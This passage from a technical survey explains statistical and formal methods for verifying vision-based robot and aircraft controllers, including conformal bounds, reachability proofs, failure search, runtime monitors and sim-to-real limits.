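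Staking all the money on each run multiplies it by 1/0.99 after a success, so it reaches 20 units after 299 clean runs, as in the fixed test. But a single failure loses it all. Staking half the money each time takes 595 clean runs to reach 20 units, and each failure adds only about 138 more. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires extra runs. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines this kind of test with simulator results to reduce the number of real trials, and illustrates the method with synthetic examples.

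Snyder and colleagues reduce the number of trials needed to compare two policies by fixing a maximum in advance. Their method, STEP, spreads the allowed error evenly over the possible stopping points. It calculates beforehand how likely two equally good policies would be to reach each combination of successes, then stops at as many combinations as it can without exceeding the allowed error. In the towel-folding test, one version of a policy succeeded in 56 percent of trials and a later version in 92 percent. STEP would have distinguished them after 19 to 23 trials of each version, depending on the chosen maximum, instead of 50.

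Policies with similar success rates still take many trials to compare. Snyder and colleagues also compared Octo and OpenVLA, two policies that follow written instructions, on placing a carrot on a plate. The observed success rates were 68 and 76 percent, and 100 trials of each policy were not enough to determine which was better. According to *Physical AI*, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 percent requires about 356 trials per policy.

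### Changing the policy after the test

A bound applies only to the exact system that produced the runs. *Physical AI* notes that even changing the control rate or the number of past observations the policy receives alters that system. Strictly, any retrained or adjusted policy needs a new set of runs.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a policy will pass by chance. Suppose a team tests a policy with 299 runs, sees a failure, adjusts the policy and tests again. If the adjustments never help and the failure rate stays at 1 percent, each set of 299 runs has a 5 percent chance of containing no failures. After 14 sets, the chance that at least one contained no failures is 51 percent. A team can guard against this by dividing its 5 percent error allowance among the attempts, for example by assigning 2.5 percent to the first and halving the amount for each later attempt. The first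 version then needs 368 runs without a failure, and the tenth needs 988.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds allow a team to train and certify a policy on the same environments. The team chooses a probability distribution *P*₀ over policies before seeing the data, and training turns it into another distribution *P*. In a common form of the bound, with confidence 1 − δ over the *N* training environments,

$$\text{failure rate} \;\le\; \text{observed rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

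Both rates are averages over policies drawn from *P*. The KL term measures how far training has moved *P* from *P*₀, so a policy that has adapted closely to its training environments gets a weaker guarantee. In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (2020), Sushant Veer and Anirudha Majumdar used this approach to train vision-based planners for a simulated drone that flies between obstacles and a simulated four-legged robot that crosses rough ground.

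The PAC-Bayes bound on the failure rate is 14.7 percent with 1,000 environments, an observed failure rate of 5 percent, a KL term of 10 and 99 percent confidence. A separate test on 1,000 new environments with the same observed rate would give a bound of about 7 percent. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when there are too few environments to set any aside for testing.

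## Statistical bounds on perception combined with reachability proofs

Counting crashes doesn't use what engineers already know about a system, such as the braking car's physics. A middle approach is to sample only the perception errors and prove the rest. Testers measure how far the network's estimates are from the true values in recorded runs, derive a bound that the errors in a new run will probably stay within, and compute a reachable set that allows for every error within that bound.

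Such a bound can supply the maximum error that a perception contract specifies. For the aircraft that halves its sideways offset at every step, the stricter contract set this maximum at 1 metre. The proof shows that the aircraft's offset stays within the limits derived from that contract if the errors stay below 1 metre throughout a run. If the statistical bound shows that they do so with 95 percent probability, the aircraft stays within those limits with at least 95 percent probability.

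### From ranks to a bound on the next error

This number usually comes from conformal prediction. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the method's uses in control. It works for any network and any error distribution, provided the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change how probable they are. Independent errors from the same conditions are exchangeable.

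Suppose testers have recorded *n* errors and a new one is about to occur. Sort all *n* + 1 by size. Leaving ties aside, the new error is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places, so it is among the *k* smallest with probability *k*/(*n* + 1). To make this probability at least 1 − α, the testers choose

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. They then use the *k*-th smallest recorded error, *R*₍ₖ₎, as their bound. If the new error is larger than *R*₍ₖ₎, at least *k* recorded errors are smaller than it, so it is not among the *k* smallest of all *n* + 1. If it is smaller than *R*₍ₖ₎, it is among them. Therefore

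$$\Pr\big(R_{n+1} \le R_{(k)}\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 99 recorded errors and α = 0.05, *k* is 95, so the bound is the fifth-largest recorded error. A finite bound requires at least (1 − α)/α records, which is 19 for α = 0.05. With fewer, *k* equals *n* + 1 and the only valid bound is infinity.

This version is called *split* conformal prediction because the testers split their data, training the network on one part and recording its errors on the other. A network usually makes smaller errors on its training images, so those errors would not be exchangeable with errors on new images.

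The 95 percent is an average over possible sets of recorded errors as well as over the new error. The errors in a particular set may be unusually small, which makes the bound too low. With 19 records, the bound is the largest recorded error, and the chance that it covers less than 90 percent of future errors is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 percent. The clean-record formula for sampled runs separates the confidence level from the share of future errors covered. It requires 59 records to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 95 percent of future errors will be smaller than the largest one recorded. Lindemann and colleagues describe corrections that let conformal prediction state both probabilities in the same way.

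### Covering a whole run

A closed-loop proof needs the perception errors to stay within bounds at every step. Testers can't simply pool the images from a run, because consecutive images resemble each other and the errors may change as the car gets closer.

Testers can calculate a separate bound for each step from the errors that different runs produced at that step. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of these bounds fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing. To cover 20 steps at 95 percent overall, each bound can have at most a 0.05/20 = 0.0025 chance of failing. That requires at least 399 recorded errors per step, and therefore 399 runs. The 238 steps of the braking car would require 4,759 runs.

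The union bound is also too conservative when failures coincide. If 20 bounds each fail in 0.25 percent of runs, and a dirty lens causes those failures in the same few runs at every step, then at least one bound fails in about 0.25 percent of runs, but the union bound allows for 5 percent. The individual bounds are then much wider than the claim requires.

Alternatively, testers can score each run by its largest error at any step. The scores of independent runs are exchangeable even though the errors within a run depend on one another, so 19 runs are enough for a bound that holds with 95 percent probability, however long the runs are.

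The drawback is that the worst step sets the bound for every step. Suppose the braking car's network is typically off by 2 metres when the obstacle is 50 metres away and by 10 centimetres when it is 5 metres away. Nearly every run that starts far away has its largest error near the beginning, so the bound exceeds 2 metres even for a car 5 metres from the obstacle. The proof may fail because it allows for errors that the network never makes at that distance.

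### Verifying a simpler controller

Some policies map images directly to commands, without producing an estimate that testers could compare with a true value. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to imitate such policies using the true state as input instead of the image. Reachability tools can handle these networks because they take two or four numbers as input rather than thousands of pixels. A guarantee for the original policy also requires a bound on how far it departs from its imitation.

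The small network is trained to copy the policy closely and to give commands that change slowly with the state, because slow change keeps the computed reachable sets tight. When these aims conflict, training prioritizes copying and updates the network only in directions that leave the commands' rate of change roughly unaffected.

Geng and colleagues then run both controllers from the same random starting states. Each pair of runs gets one score, the largest distance between the two states at any time:

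$$R = \max_{0 \le t \le T} \big\| s_t^{\text{image}} - s_t^{\text{simple}} \big\|_1$$

The distance is the sum of the differences in all the state variables. With 60 pairs for each region of starting states and α = 0.05, *k* is 58, so the third-largest score becomes the bound. They widen every reachable set of the simple controller by this amount. In a second version, they compare commands instead of states and widen the range of possible commands at every step.

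They tested both versions on a pendulum, on CartPole and on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. Each system had to be in a goal region at the end of the run. The table shows the share of truly safe cells of starting states that each method verified. A cell counted as truly safe if ten simulated runs from it all ended in the goal region. "Sampling alone" uses conformal prediction on the same data without a reachability proof.

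| Task | Sampling alone | Widened states | Widened commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain Car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| CartPole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

Adding a proof that widens the states therefore verified more cells in all three tasks. Widening the commands instead did worse because the extra width at one step enlarges the set from which the next step starts. These figures are for several simple controllers, each responsible for part of the state space. With a single controller, the version that widens the commands verified only 6 percent of the pendulum's safe cells. Of the cells that the methods in the table declared safe, at least 97.9 percent were safe in simulation.

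The proof covers every run of the simple controller from the given starting states. The image-based policy stays within the measured distance of such a run only with some probability, taken over the random draw of both a new start from the region and the 60 calibration starts. Geng and colleagues word their theorem as if the widened sets contained all of the policy's runs from the region with 95 percent probability, but the conformal bound supports this only for a single random start. Two of the 60 recorded pairs usually exceed the bound, although their runs may still lie inside the widened sets because those sets are larger than necessary.

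Their theory also assumes that each state produces exactly one image. To see how much this matters, they added random noise to the state before generating its image. At the higher of two noise levels, the share of safe pendulum cells they could verify fell from 79 to 53 percent, but "safe" verdicts were still almost always correct.

### Larger errors where they occur

When errors are large in one phase of a run and small in another, a single bound is unnecessarily loose. One remedy is to divide the error at each step by the typical error at that step before taking the largest value. In the braking example, a bound of 1.5 on this score would allow errors of 3 metres early in the run and 15 centimetres near the obstacle. The typical errors must be estimated from runs separate from those used to compute the bound. But the step number is a poor guide to the typical error when runs start at different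 distances, because some cars are already close to the obstacle at step 1.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) therefore tie the bound to the state in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They divide the state space into regions *S*₁ to *S*_M. In each region that a run passes through, it gets a separate score, its largest error there:

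$$R_i = \max_{t:\, s_t \in S_i} \big| \hat y_t - y_t \big|$$

Here *y* is the true value and *ŷ* the network's estimate. Conformal prediction turns the scores for region *i* into a bound that fails with probability at most αᵢ. If the αᵢ add up to 0.05, all the bounds hold throughout a run with at least 95 percent probability. This is again a union bound, but over a few regions instead of many steps. With seven regions and equal αᵢ, each bound needs at least 139 runs, compared with at least 1,799 if each of 90 steps had its own bound.

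A search procedure chooses the boundaries between regions and distributes the 5 percent among them. It favours tight bounds in regions that runs visit often and early in the run, where looseness grows over the remaining steps. The bounds come from runs that the search did not use.

For Mountain Car, the network estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel image. Geng and colleagues blurred the images, which made the errors vary strongly with position. They used 500 simulated runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the bounds and 2,000 for testing. The next table compares their bounds with bounds weighted by time step, using the version of each that gave the smallest reachable sets. Size is the sum of the sets' widths over the 90 steps, and coverage is the share of test runs that stayed within the error bounds.

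| Bounds | Size of reachable sets | Coverage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By time step | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| 2 regions | 9.50 | 95.2% | 96 hours |
| 4 regions | 5.25 | 95.2% | 111 hours |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |

With seven regions, the reachable sets are 21 percent smaller than with error bounds for each time step, but using two regions gives much worse results than using none. More regions also take longer to analyze. When a reachable set crosses a region boundary, the analysis has to follow each part separately with its own error bound, and the number of these branches grows with further crossings.

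The second test was a simulated model-scale racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner instead of a camera. The best version, with nine regions, reduced the total area of the reachable sets by only about half a percent, from 2.469 to 2.456 square metres, and raised the guaranteed distance from the walls from about 20 to 21 centimetres. This car always steers fully left or fully right, which itself creates many branches, so Geng and colleagues merged similar ones. Raising the limit from 25 to 100 branches per step increased the guaranteed clearance from 9 to 21 centimetres, but also increased the running time from 49 to 109 hours.

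In both tests, the proof covers every starting state in the stated set and every sequence of perception errors within the regional bounds. A run's errors will probably, but not certainly, stay within those bounds. This probability is taken over the run's starting state and perception errors, both drawn from the same distribution as in the calibration runs, which must use the same controller. The results on blurred images don't show that the guarantee holds when conditions change, because the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs.

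Other researchers put statistical perception bounds into interval Markov models, which give each possible transition a range of probabilities.

### Sampled starts and worst-case images

Another approach is to sample the starting states and prove safety for the worst-case images. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this semi-probabilistic verification in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*. They justify it by arguing that recorded driving data can show where vehicles start, but that nobody can describe how often each combination of light, texture and background occurs.

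As in the taxiing proofs, an image generator *G* produces an image from a state *s* and a latent *z*. For each of *N* sampled starting states, a verifier checks whether the vehicle stays safe for *K* steps whatever values the latent takes. To extend the result to the real camera, Ma and colleagues combine the generator with pixel noise, a step that Sydney Katz and colleagues left to future work. They assume that for every state and every environment, some latent gives an image within ε of the real one, so a proof that allows for image changes of up to ε also covers the real images.

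If the verifier succeeds for *V* of the *N* starts, then with confidence 1 − δ

$$\Pr(\text{safe for } K \text{ steps}) \;\ge\; \frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share is likely to be from the true one. Ma and colleagues sampled 2,000 starts. For a sample of that size, the bound subtracts 3 percentage points from the observed share at 95 percent confidence, so the guarantee cannot exceed 97 percent even if every start passes. In that case, the clean-record formula would give 99.85 percent from the same data, without any further verification.

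Each proof starts from a single state, which avoids the looseness of starting from a whole cell. The number of proofs doesn't grow with the number of state variables. But the proofs don't cover starting states between the sampled ones.

For each start that passes, the proof holds for every sequence of images the generator can produce, with the allowance of ε if the verifier includes it. The bound on the share of all starts with this property is only probabilistic, because it comes from a random sample of 2,000 starts, and δ accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample. The method assigns no probabilities to images, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how often the sun is low.

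A controller trained only to drive well may still be hard to verify, so Ma and colleagues also train for the proof. They begin with a network that imitates a conventional controller and add a safety term to its training objective:

$$L_{\text{safety}} = \frac{|\overline{\sigma}_K| + |\underline{\sigma}_K|}{K-1}$$

Here $\overline{\sigma}_K$ and $\underline{\sigma}_K$ are the verifier's upper and lower bounds on how far the vehicle strays from the lane centre. The term is large if the vehicle drifts or the bounds are loose. Training returns more often to the starting states where this term is large, and lengthens the run in stages.

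They tested the method on simulated taxiing, simulated lane following and a 1:10-scale car in a physical miniature city. In all three settings, their controllers had higher guaranteed probabilities of staying in the lane than controllers from three earlier methods for safe learning, and drove about as well. The experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from safer driving and how much from controllers that are easier to analyze. The version published at the AAAI conference (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also covers a simulated drone that has to avoid obstacles.

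The assumption about ε is the weak point. Ma and colleagues don't report a measured value of ε for any of their generators, which produce 8 by 16 pixel greyscale images. For the physical car, they adapted the simulator's generator using 400 hand-labelled photographs, and a sample of that size can't show that every possible photograph has a close match. Conformal bounds avoid this assumption because they are calculated from directly measured errors, without a generator.

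### A bad region behind a good average

All three methods bound the average failure rate, which can be low even if the system always fails in part of the state space. Suppose the braking car's starting distances are spread evenly between 0 and 60 metres, and its perception fails in every run that starts beyond 57.6 metres. Those are 4 percent of all runs, so a 95 percent bound can be valid even though it fails in every one of them. If the car later starts mostly from beyond 57.6 metres, it will fail in most runs.

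In the pendulum experiment of Geng and colleagues, such an area could cover 31 whole adjacent cells, because they calculated one bound for each region of 625 cells and the permitted 5 percent could all lie together. In their simulations, 99.85 percent of the cells that the state-widening version classified as safe were safe, which suggests that this rarely happened. This evidence applies only to this pendulum and is not part of the guarantee.

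Lindemann and colleagues note that a guarantee for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite set of possible inputs. A second network can predict the size of the error for each input, and testers can then calibrate the ratio of actual to predicted error. This makes the bound wider where the predicted error is large, but the 95 percent guarantee still holds only on average over all inputs.

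State-dependent bounds go further, because each region's bound comes only from the runs that enter that region. If perception is poor beyond 57.6 metres and a region boundary lies there, the large errors set the bound for the region beyond it, however accurate the runs are elsewhere, and the proof must account for those errors.

This depends on where the boundaries lie, and Geng and colleagues search for boundaries that make the reachable sets tight, not ones that detect dangerous areas. A region that runs seldom visit has little effect on the search, even if perception is terrible there. The search also tends to give regions with large errors a bigger share of the permitted 5 percent, because that tightens their bounds the most. The guarantee can therefore be weakest where perception is worst. The procedure merges any region without data into the neighbour with the smallest error bound.

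The regions also divide only the state space, so a region for "20 to 30 metres" mixes clear days with fog. Engineers can define separate classes for conditions such as fog before collecting data, and calculate a bound for each class. With 20 classes and 95 percent coverage in each, this takes at least 380 runs, compared with 19 for a single class. Each bound still holds only on average within its class, and a condition without its own class has no separate bound.

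## Searching for failures and training for robustness without a formal guarantee

A 95 percent guarantee can hold for a policy that always fails in one small region of the state space. Some researchers look for such regions by running the policy in a simulator and steering the search towards failures. They use what they find to retrain the policy or to build a monitor that detects failures during operation.

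The main argument for this approach is that it can be applied to large policies. The closed-loop proofs described so far cover controllers with a few layers, and many robot and driving policies are far too large for them. Fixing a failure in a large policy makes that policy safer, which a proof about a small stand-in doesn't do.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes such repairs to a household robot's policy. The developers found that their 2025 policy often stopped before completing its goal, so they cut the part of the demonstrations that had taught it to stop early. They also limited the policy's torso commands to postures that appeared in the demonstrations. On ten tasks that they reviewed in both years, full success rose from 20 to 36 percent. The robot fell less often, but failed to pick up or place objects accurately about as often as before. The developers made several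 changes at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### Where soundness is lost

Giving up soundness means accepting that the method may find nothing wrong with an unsafe policy. This can happen for four reasons:

- The search tries only some of the possible starts, scenes and disturbances.
- Its optimizer may settle on the worst run in one neighbourhood and miss a worse one elsewhere.
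- Some methods use a *value function*, which estimates how a run from each state will end, and the estimate may be wrong.
- The simulator may not show what a real camera would record.

Proofs share the last weakness, because their camera models can also be wrong. Within its model, a sound proof rules out the other three.

### Searching for a likely sequence of disturbances

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, started with a taxiing controller that had done well in ordinary tests. In 400 random simulations, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centre line after 20 seconds. They then let a reinforcement-learning algorithm disturb the camera images, with this reward:

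$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the aircraft has left the taxiway} \\ \log p(a) & \text{for each disturbance } a \text{ along the way} \\ -\alpha - \beta \cdot \text{distance to failure} & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \end{cases}$$

The constants α and β are very large, so the algorithm first learns to cause a failure. Among failing runs, the one with the highest total reward has the highest product of the probabilities *p*(*a*), so it is the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

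An image of 128 pixels allows too many disturbances to try one by one. Julian and colleagues therefore reduced the choice at each step to a single number, which sets how much any pixel may change and whether to push the rudder command up or down. Marabou, a neural-network verifier, then finds which pixel changes within that limit push the command furthest in that direction.

A toy controller shows why this works better than random noise. Suppose its command is a weighted sum of 128 pixels, with each weight either +0.1 or −0.1. If every pixel changes by 0.02 in the direction of its weight's sign, the command changes by 0.256. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the best of 5,000 random patterns typically changes the command by only about 0.08.

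The table shows some results for the real controller, which receives one image per second. Brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Largest change per pixel | Options per step | Steps until the aircraft leaves the taxiway | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 2 | No failure found | – |
| 0.027 | 2 | No failure found | – |
| 0.028 | 2 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.035 | 2 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | 2 | 11 | −98.1 |
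| 0.035 | 6 | 46 | −249.5 |

At a limit of 0.04, pushing the aircraft left at every step takes it off the taxiway. At 0.035 that no longer works, but the search found that turning the aircraft right first and then sharply left does. The disturbances had the most effect when the aircraft crossed the centre line in a gap between two dashes. Julian and colleagues repeated the run from other positions along the taxiway, and the aircraft reached the edge only when it crossed in such a gap. An engineer can use this finding, for instance by adding training images of the gaps.

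In the last row of the table, the six options per step include both options from the two-option search, so the optimizer could have found the 21-step failure. It missed that failure and returned one with a much lower likelihood.

"Most likely" is also relative here, because the likelihoods are useful for ranking failures but not for estimating how often they happen. The log-likelihoods correspond to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a change of 0.028 is 2.8 standard deviations. Under that distribution, the chance of 26 independent changes in a row that are all at least this large is about 3 in 10⁶⁰. This is a poor estimate for real taxiways, where a disturbance such as a long skid mark would affect many successive images in a similar way.

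### Working backward from the edge of the runway

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, leave the images undisturbed and search for starting states from which the policy fails. For the taxiing aircraft, let ℓ(*s*) be the distance to the nearest edge of the runway, which is negative once the aircraft has left it. The value *V* of a state is the smallest ℓ on the run that starts there. In discrete steps, it follows from the value of the next state:

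$$V_t(s) = \min\big\{\ell(s),\; V_{t+1}(s')\big\}, \qquad s' = f\big(s,\, C(P(s,e))\big)$$

If an aircraft is 4 metres inside the edge, then 1 metre inside, then 1 metre beyond it, its starting state has a value of at most −1, so it counts as failing. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time version of this calculation.

The method saves time because it needs only one image per state. Chakraborty and Bansal rendered an image at each point of a grid with 101 offsets, 101 headings and 101 positions along the runway, and recorded the controller's command. The whole analysis took 6.5 hours. They estimate that simulating a full run from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days, because each run needs a new image at every step. The controller's size affects the analysis only by changing how long each command takes to compute.

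The result is an approximation because the commands are known only at the grid points. Neighbouring points are 22 centimetres apart across the runway and 1.5 metres apart along it, so a small failing region could lie between them.

Chakraborty and Bansal repeated the calculation with perfect position estimates to separate perception failures from starts where the steering rule would have failed anyway. The image-based controller had more failing states, especially near the runway's edges. One unexpected group of failures occurred because the network mistook a painted marking at the side of the runway for the centre line. When they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied safely from those starts. It also did so at night, when the marking was hard to see, but other starts that were safe in the morning failed at night because the centre line was too dark.

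They applied the same method to a wheeled robot that navigates an office by camera, using a grid of 24 million states. This took 6.5 days, whereas full simulations would have taken an estimated 11,000 days. The robot clipped table corners and tried to drive through gaps too narrow for it. It also drove into one particular wall, but stopped doing so when they changed the wall's colour.

### A detector, a fallback and a retrained controller

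A grid becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. To include the time of day and cloud cover, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal later trained a neural network to approximate the value function (*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, 2024). The sign of the network's output labels any simulated image automatically, and a negative value means that the image belongs to a run that will leave the runway.

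They trained a failure detector with these labels on 240,000 images from three runways in the morning and at night. They used conformal prediction to set its threshold to catch 99.5 percent of failure images. On evening images from the same three runways and two new ones, the detector caught 99.2 percent of failures on average. At one of the new runways it caught 99.9 percent, but it raised so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was only 70 to 72 percent.

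The 99.5 percent refers to failures as the value function defines them. If that network wrongly labels a failing state as safe, the detector learns the same mistake, and the missed failure isn't counted as an error.

Detection helps only if the aircraft can respond. In one version, the aircraft slows down by 0.01 m/s each time the detector flags an image, which reduced the share of failing states from 25.75 to 14.83 percent. At the reported 25 images per second, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s needs 20 seconds of continuous alarms to stop, but the original analysis covered runs of 10 seconds. If the analysis of this slowing fallback also covered 10 seconds, some of the improvement may come from aircraft that leave the runway after those 10 seconds.

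Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained the controller on failure images from one runway, labelled with the aircraft's true position. The failing region shrank by 20 percent. On a different runway, the average estimation error over 125 runs fell by 10 percent, but some starts that had been safe now failed. In some of the remaining failures there, another runway merged from the right, which did not happen in any of the added images. The researchers suggest more rounds of searching and retraining.

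Retraining can also improve a network just by adding more data. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes an experiment designed to rule this out. A Berkeley team searched six scene parameters for failures of a Boeing taxiing network, without knowing which images Boeing had trained it on. When retraining, they kept the number of images and the training settings the same, so only the choice of images differed.

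### Training on altered images

Retraining repairs failures that someone has found. Developers can also alter images throughout training, in the hope of preventing failures that nobody has found. The simplest way is to vary lighting, colours and textures at random. Worst-case training, often called adversarial training, looks for the most harmful change to each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{|\eta_j| \le \delta}\; \big(C_\theta(x_i + \eta) - u_i\big)^2$$

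For each training image *x*ᵢ with correct command *u*ᵢ, the inner step searches for the pixel changes η, each no larger than δ, that make the network's command most wrong. The outer step then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce that error.

For the toy controller that adds up 128 pixels, the worst change increases the size of the error by 0.256 when δ is 0.02. Halving all the weights halves this sensitivity but also halves the response to the runway line. Training therefore has to find weights that make the controller respond to the line and to little else. If no such weights exist, the controller becomes less accurate on ordinary images.

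A deep network has no simple formula for the worst change to an image, so developers usually approximate it with a few steps of gradient-based search. If the search misses the worst change, the network looks less sensitive than it is. Set-based training avoids this problem by minimizing a computed upper bound on the error. Like any result for small pixel changes, the bound doesn't cover a misleading runway marking.

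Training on altered images also doesn't teach a policy how to recover from positions that the human driver never reached. In their survey of learned driving systems, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how the driving system ChauffeurNet addressed this by adding synthetic perturbations to its training data. They conclude that robustness depends on how the training data represent recovery as well as the network's design.

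### Monitoring large robot policies

Recent robot monitors often use a *world model*, here a network that predicts the next camera images. If the prediction is uncertain or wrong, the robot may be in an unfamiliar situation. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained such a model for a two-armed robot that performs maintenance in a data centre. An existing NVIDIA network compresses the images, and the model predicts these compressed versions. Its failure detection rate was 3.8 percent better than the next-best learned method's, with about one twentieth of the trainable parameters. This result doesn't show that the robot fails less often.

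*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) describes a related monitor that uses two world models, one trained on 14 videos of a robot reading gauges successfully and the other on 14 videos of failed readings. The monitor reports a success if only the first model predicts a new video well, a known failure if only the second does, and an anomaly, such as glare or deep shadow, if neither does. It was right more than 90 percent of the time and gave its answer earlier than a human observer. But the test included only 37 videos of known failures, so even if the monitor had caught them all, its true miss rate could be as high as 7.8 percent at 95 percent confidence. Ho and colleagues set their thresholds with conformal prediction but don't claim its guarantee, because lighting, operators and hardware can change after calibration.

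*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines two detectors. One checks for erratic changes in the policy's actions, and the other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is still making progress. According to the same work, some failures may fit neither category, and a guarantee would require calibration data from failed as well as successful runs.

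### Screening actions before the robot executes them

A monitor can also check actions before they are carried out. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds such a monitor for a vision-language-action model, a large policy that turns images and written instructions into actions. The policy proposes five actions at a time, and the monitor scores them. If the score is too low, the policy makes another proposal, up to a limit of five.

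They tested the gate on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with 10,000 runs in each of four task groups.

| Task group | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 72.3% | 81.3% |
| LIBERO-Object | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 39.5% | 45.7% |
| Average | 30.8% | 37.6% |

Choosing at random among several proposals gave no consistent improvement, so the gain came from the scores, not the extra attempts. The underlying policy was unusually weak, which Sun and colleagues attribute to how its training data was cleaned. On six tasks the policy already did well, the gate raised the average success rate from 86.5 to 90.7 percent, removing almost a third of the failures. It also increased the average computing time per step from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds.

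In a separate test, the gate let through only 2 percent of invalid actions. However, an action counted as invalid when another learned network, which estimates how well the task will go, gave it a low score. In failed runs, the gate still approved 52 percent of proposals on average, compared with 84 percent in successful runs.

The gate also can't stop the robot. It doesn't check the first 20 steps of a run, and if it rejects every proposal, the robot still executes the one with the highest predicted benefit. This makes sense for improving success rates in simulation. A robot working near people would need a safe alternative, such as standing still, and someone would have to show that standing still is safe.

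### Benchmark scores for driving

A common test of learned driving systems compares the planned path with the path a human driver took in the same recorded scene. Each new plan starts from the human's position, not from where the previous plan would have put the car, so the test can't show whether small errors build up into a collision. In their survey, Guan and colleagues conclude that such scores alone are limited evidence of safe driving. Newer benchmarks also use simulations in which the system's own actions determine what happens next, but Guan and colleagues still count runtime safety assurance among the open problems. The survey leaves out proprietary systems whose developers have published too little technical detail, so it can't show how well companies test the cars they operate.

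### What an empty search shows

In the taxiing tests, finding no failure was often weak evidence of robustness. Chakraborty and Bansal needed 145 random simulations on average to find the misleading runway marking once. At that rate, 100 random runs would miss it about half the time. When Julian and colleagues applied the strongest of 5,000 random disturbances at each step, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centre line. Disturbances found with Marabou under the same limit on pixel changes took it off the taxiway within 21 steps.

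A guided search finds more failures than random sampling, but the result is harder to interpret when it finds none. The failure-rate bound for a test with no failures doesn't apply, because it assumes randomly sampled conditions and an optimizer chose these. Finding no failures is stronger evidence of robustness when the same search, with the same effort, found failures in an earlier version of the policy. But retraining can also move failures to conditions where the search is less likely to find them.

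The failures that a search does find are much firmer evidence. Anyone with the simulator can replay the run and watch the aircraft leave the runway, without trusting the optimizer or verifier that found it. A state that only has a negative estimated value doesn't count as a failure until someone has simulated a run from it. A search can also use a far more realistic simulator than a proof can, because it only has to run the simulator, while a proof needs a camera model simple enough to analyze. The generator in the proof by Sydney Katz and colleagues had no input for the position along the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal could vary that position, which led them to the marking.

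A simulator is a model, so a failure found in it may never occur on a real runway. An engineer can check a specific failure by photographing the real marking from the same position and running the network on the photograph, but no single photograph can confirm a claim about every image the camera might record.

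## Whether a guarantee survives the move from the model to the real camera

Every guarantee described so far depends on an assumption about images that the camera has yet to record. A proof depends on its camera model covering those images, but Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their image generator to the camera it replaces. A bound from sampled runs depends on conditions in use resembling those in the test. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that conclusions from simulation-based testing depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent the real ones. A short calculation shows how much a guarantee can weaken when either assumption is false.

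### Adding the model's error to the failure rate

Suppose the assumption holds throughout a run with probability at least 1 − *a*, and the system is safe with probability at least 1 − *b* whenever it holds. A failure while the assumption holds has a probability of at most *b*. A run in which the assumption breaks has a probability of at most *a*, whether or not it ends in failure. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le a + b.$$

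For an exact proof, *b* is zero, so the failure rate is at most *a*. In the braking benchmark, a run has up to 238 images, and the assumption is that all of them belong to the set the proof covers. If one real image in 10,000 falls outside that set, *a* can be as high as 2.4 percent.

For a sampled bound, *b* is the failure rate that the test established. The other term, *a*, is the *total variation distance* between runs in the test and runs in use, which is the largest difference in any one event's probability between the two. The probability of a crash is therefore at most *a* higher in use than in the test.

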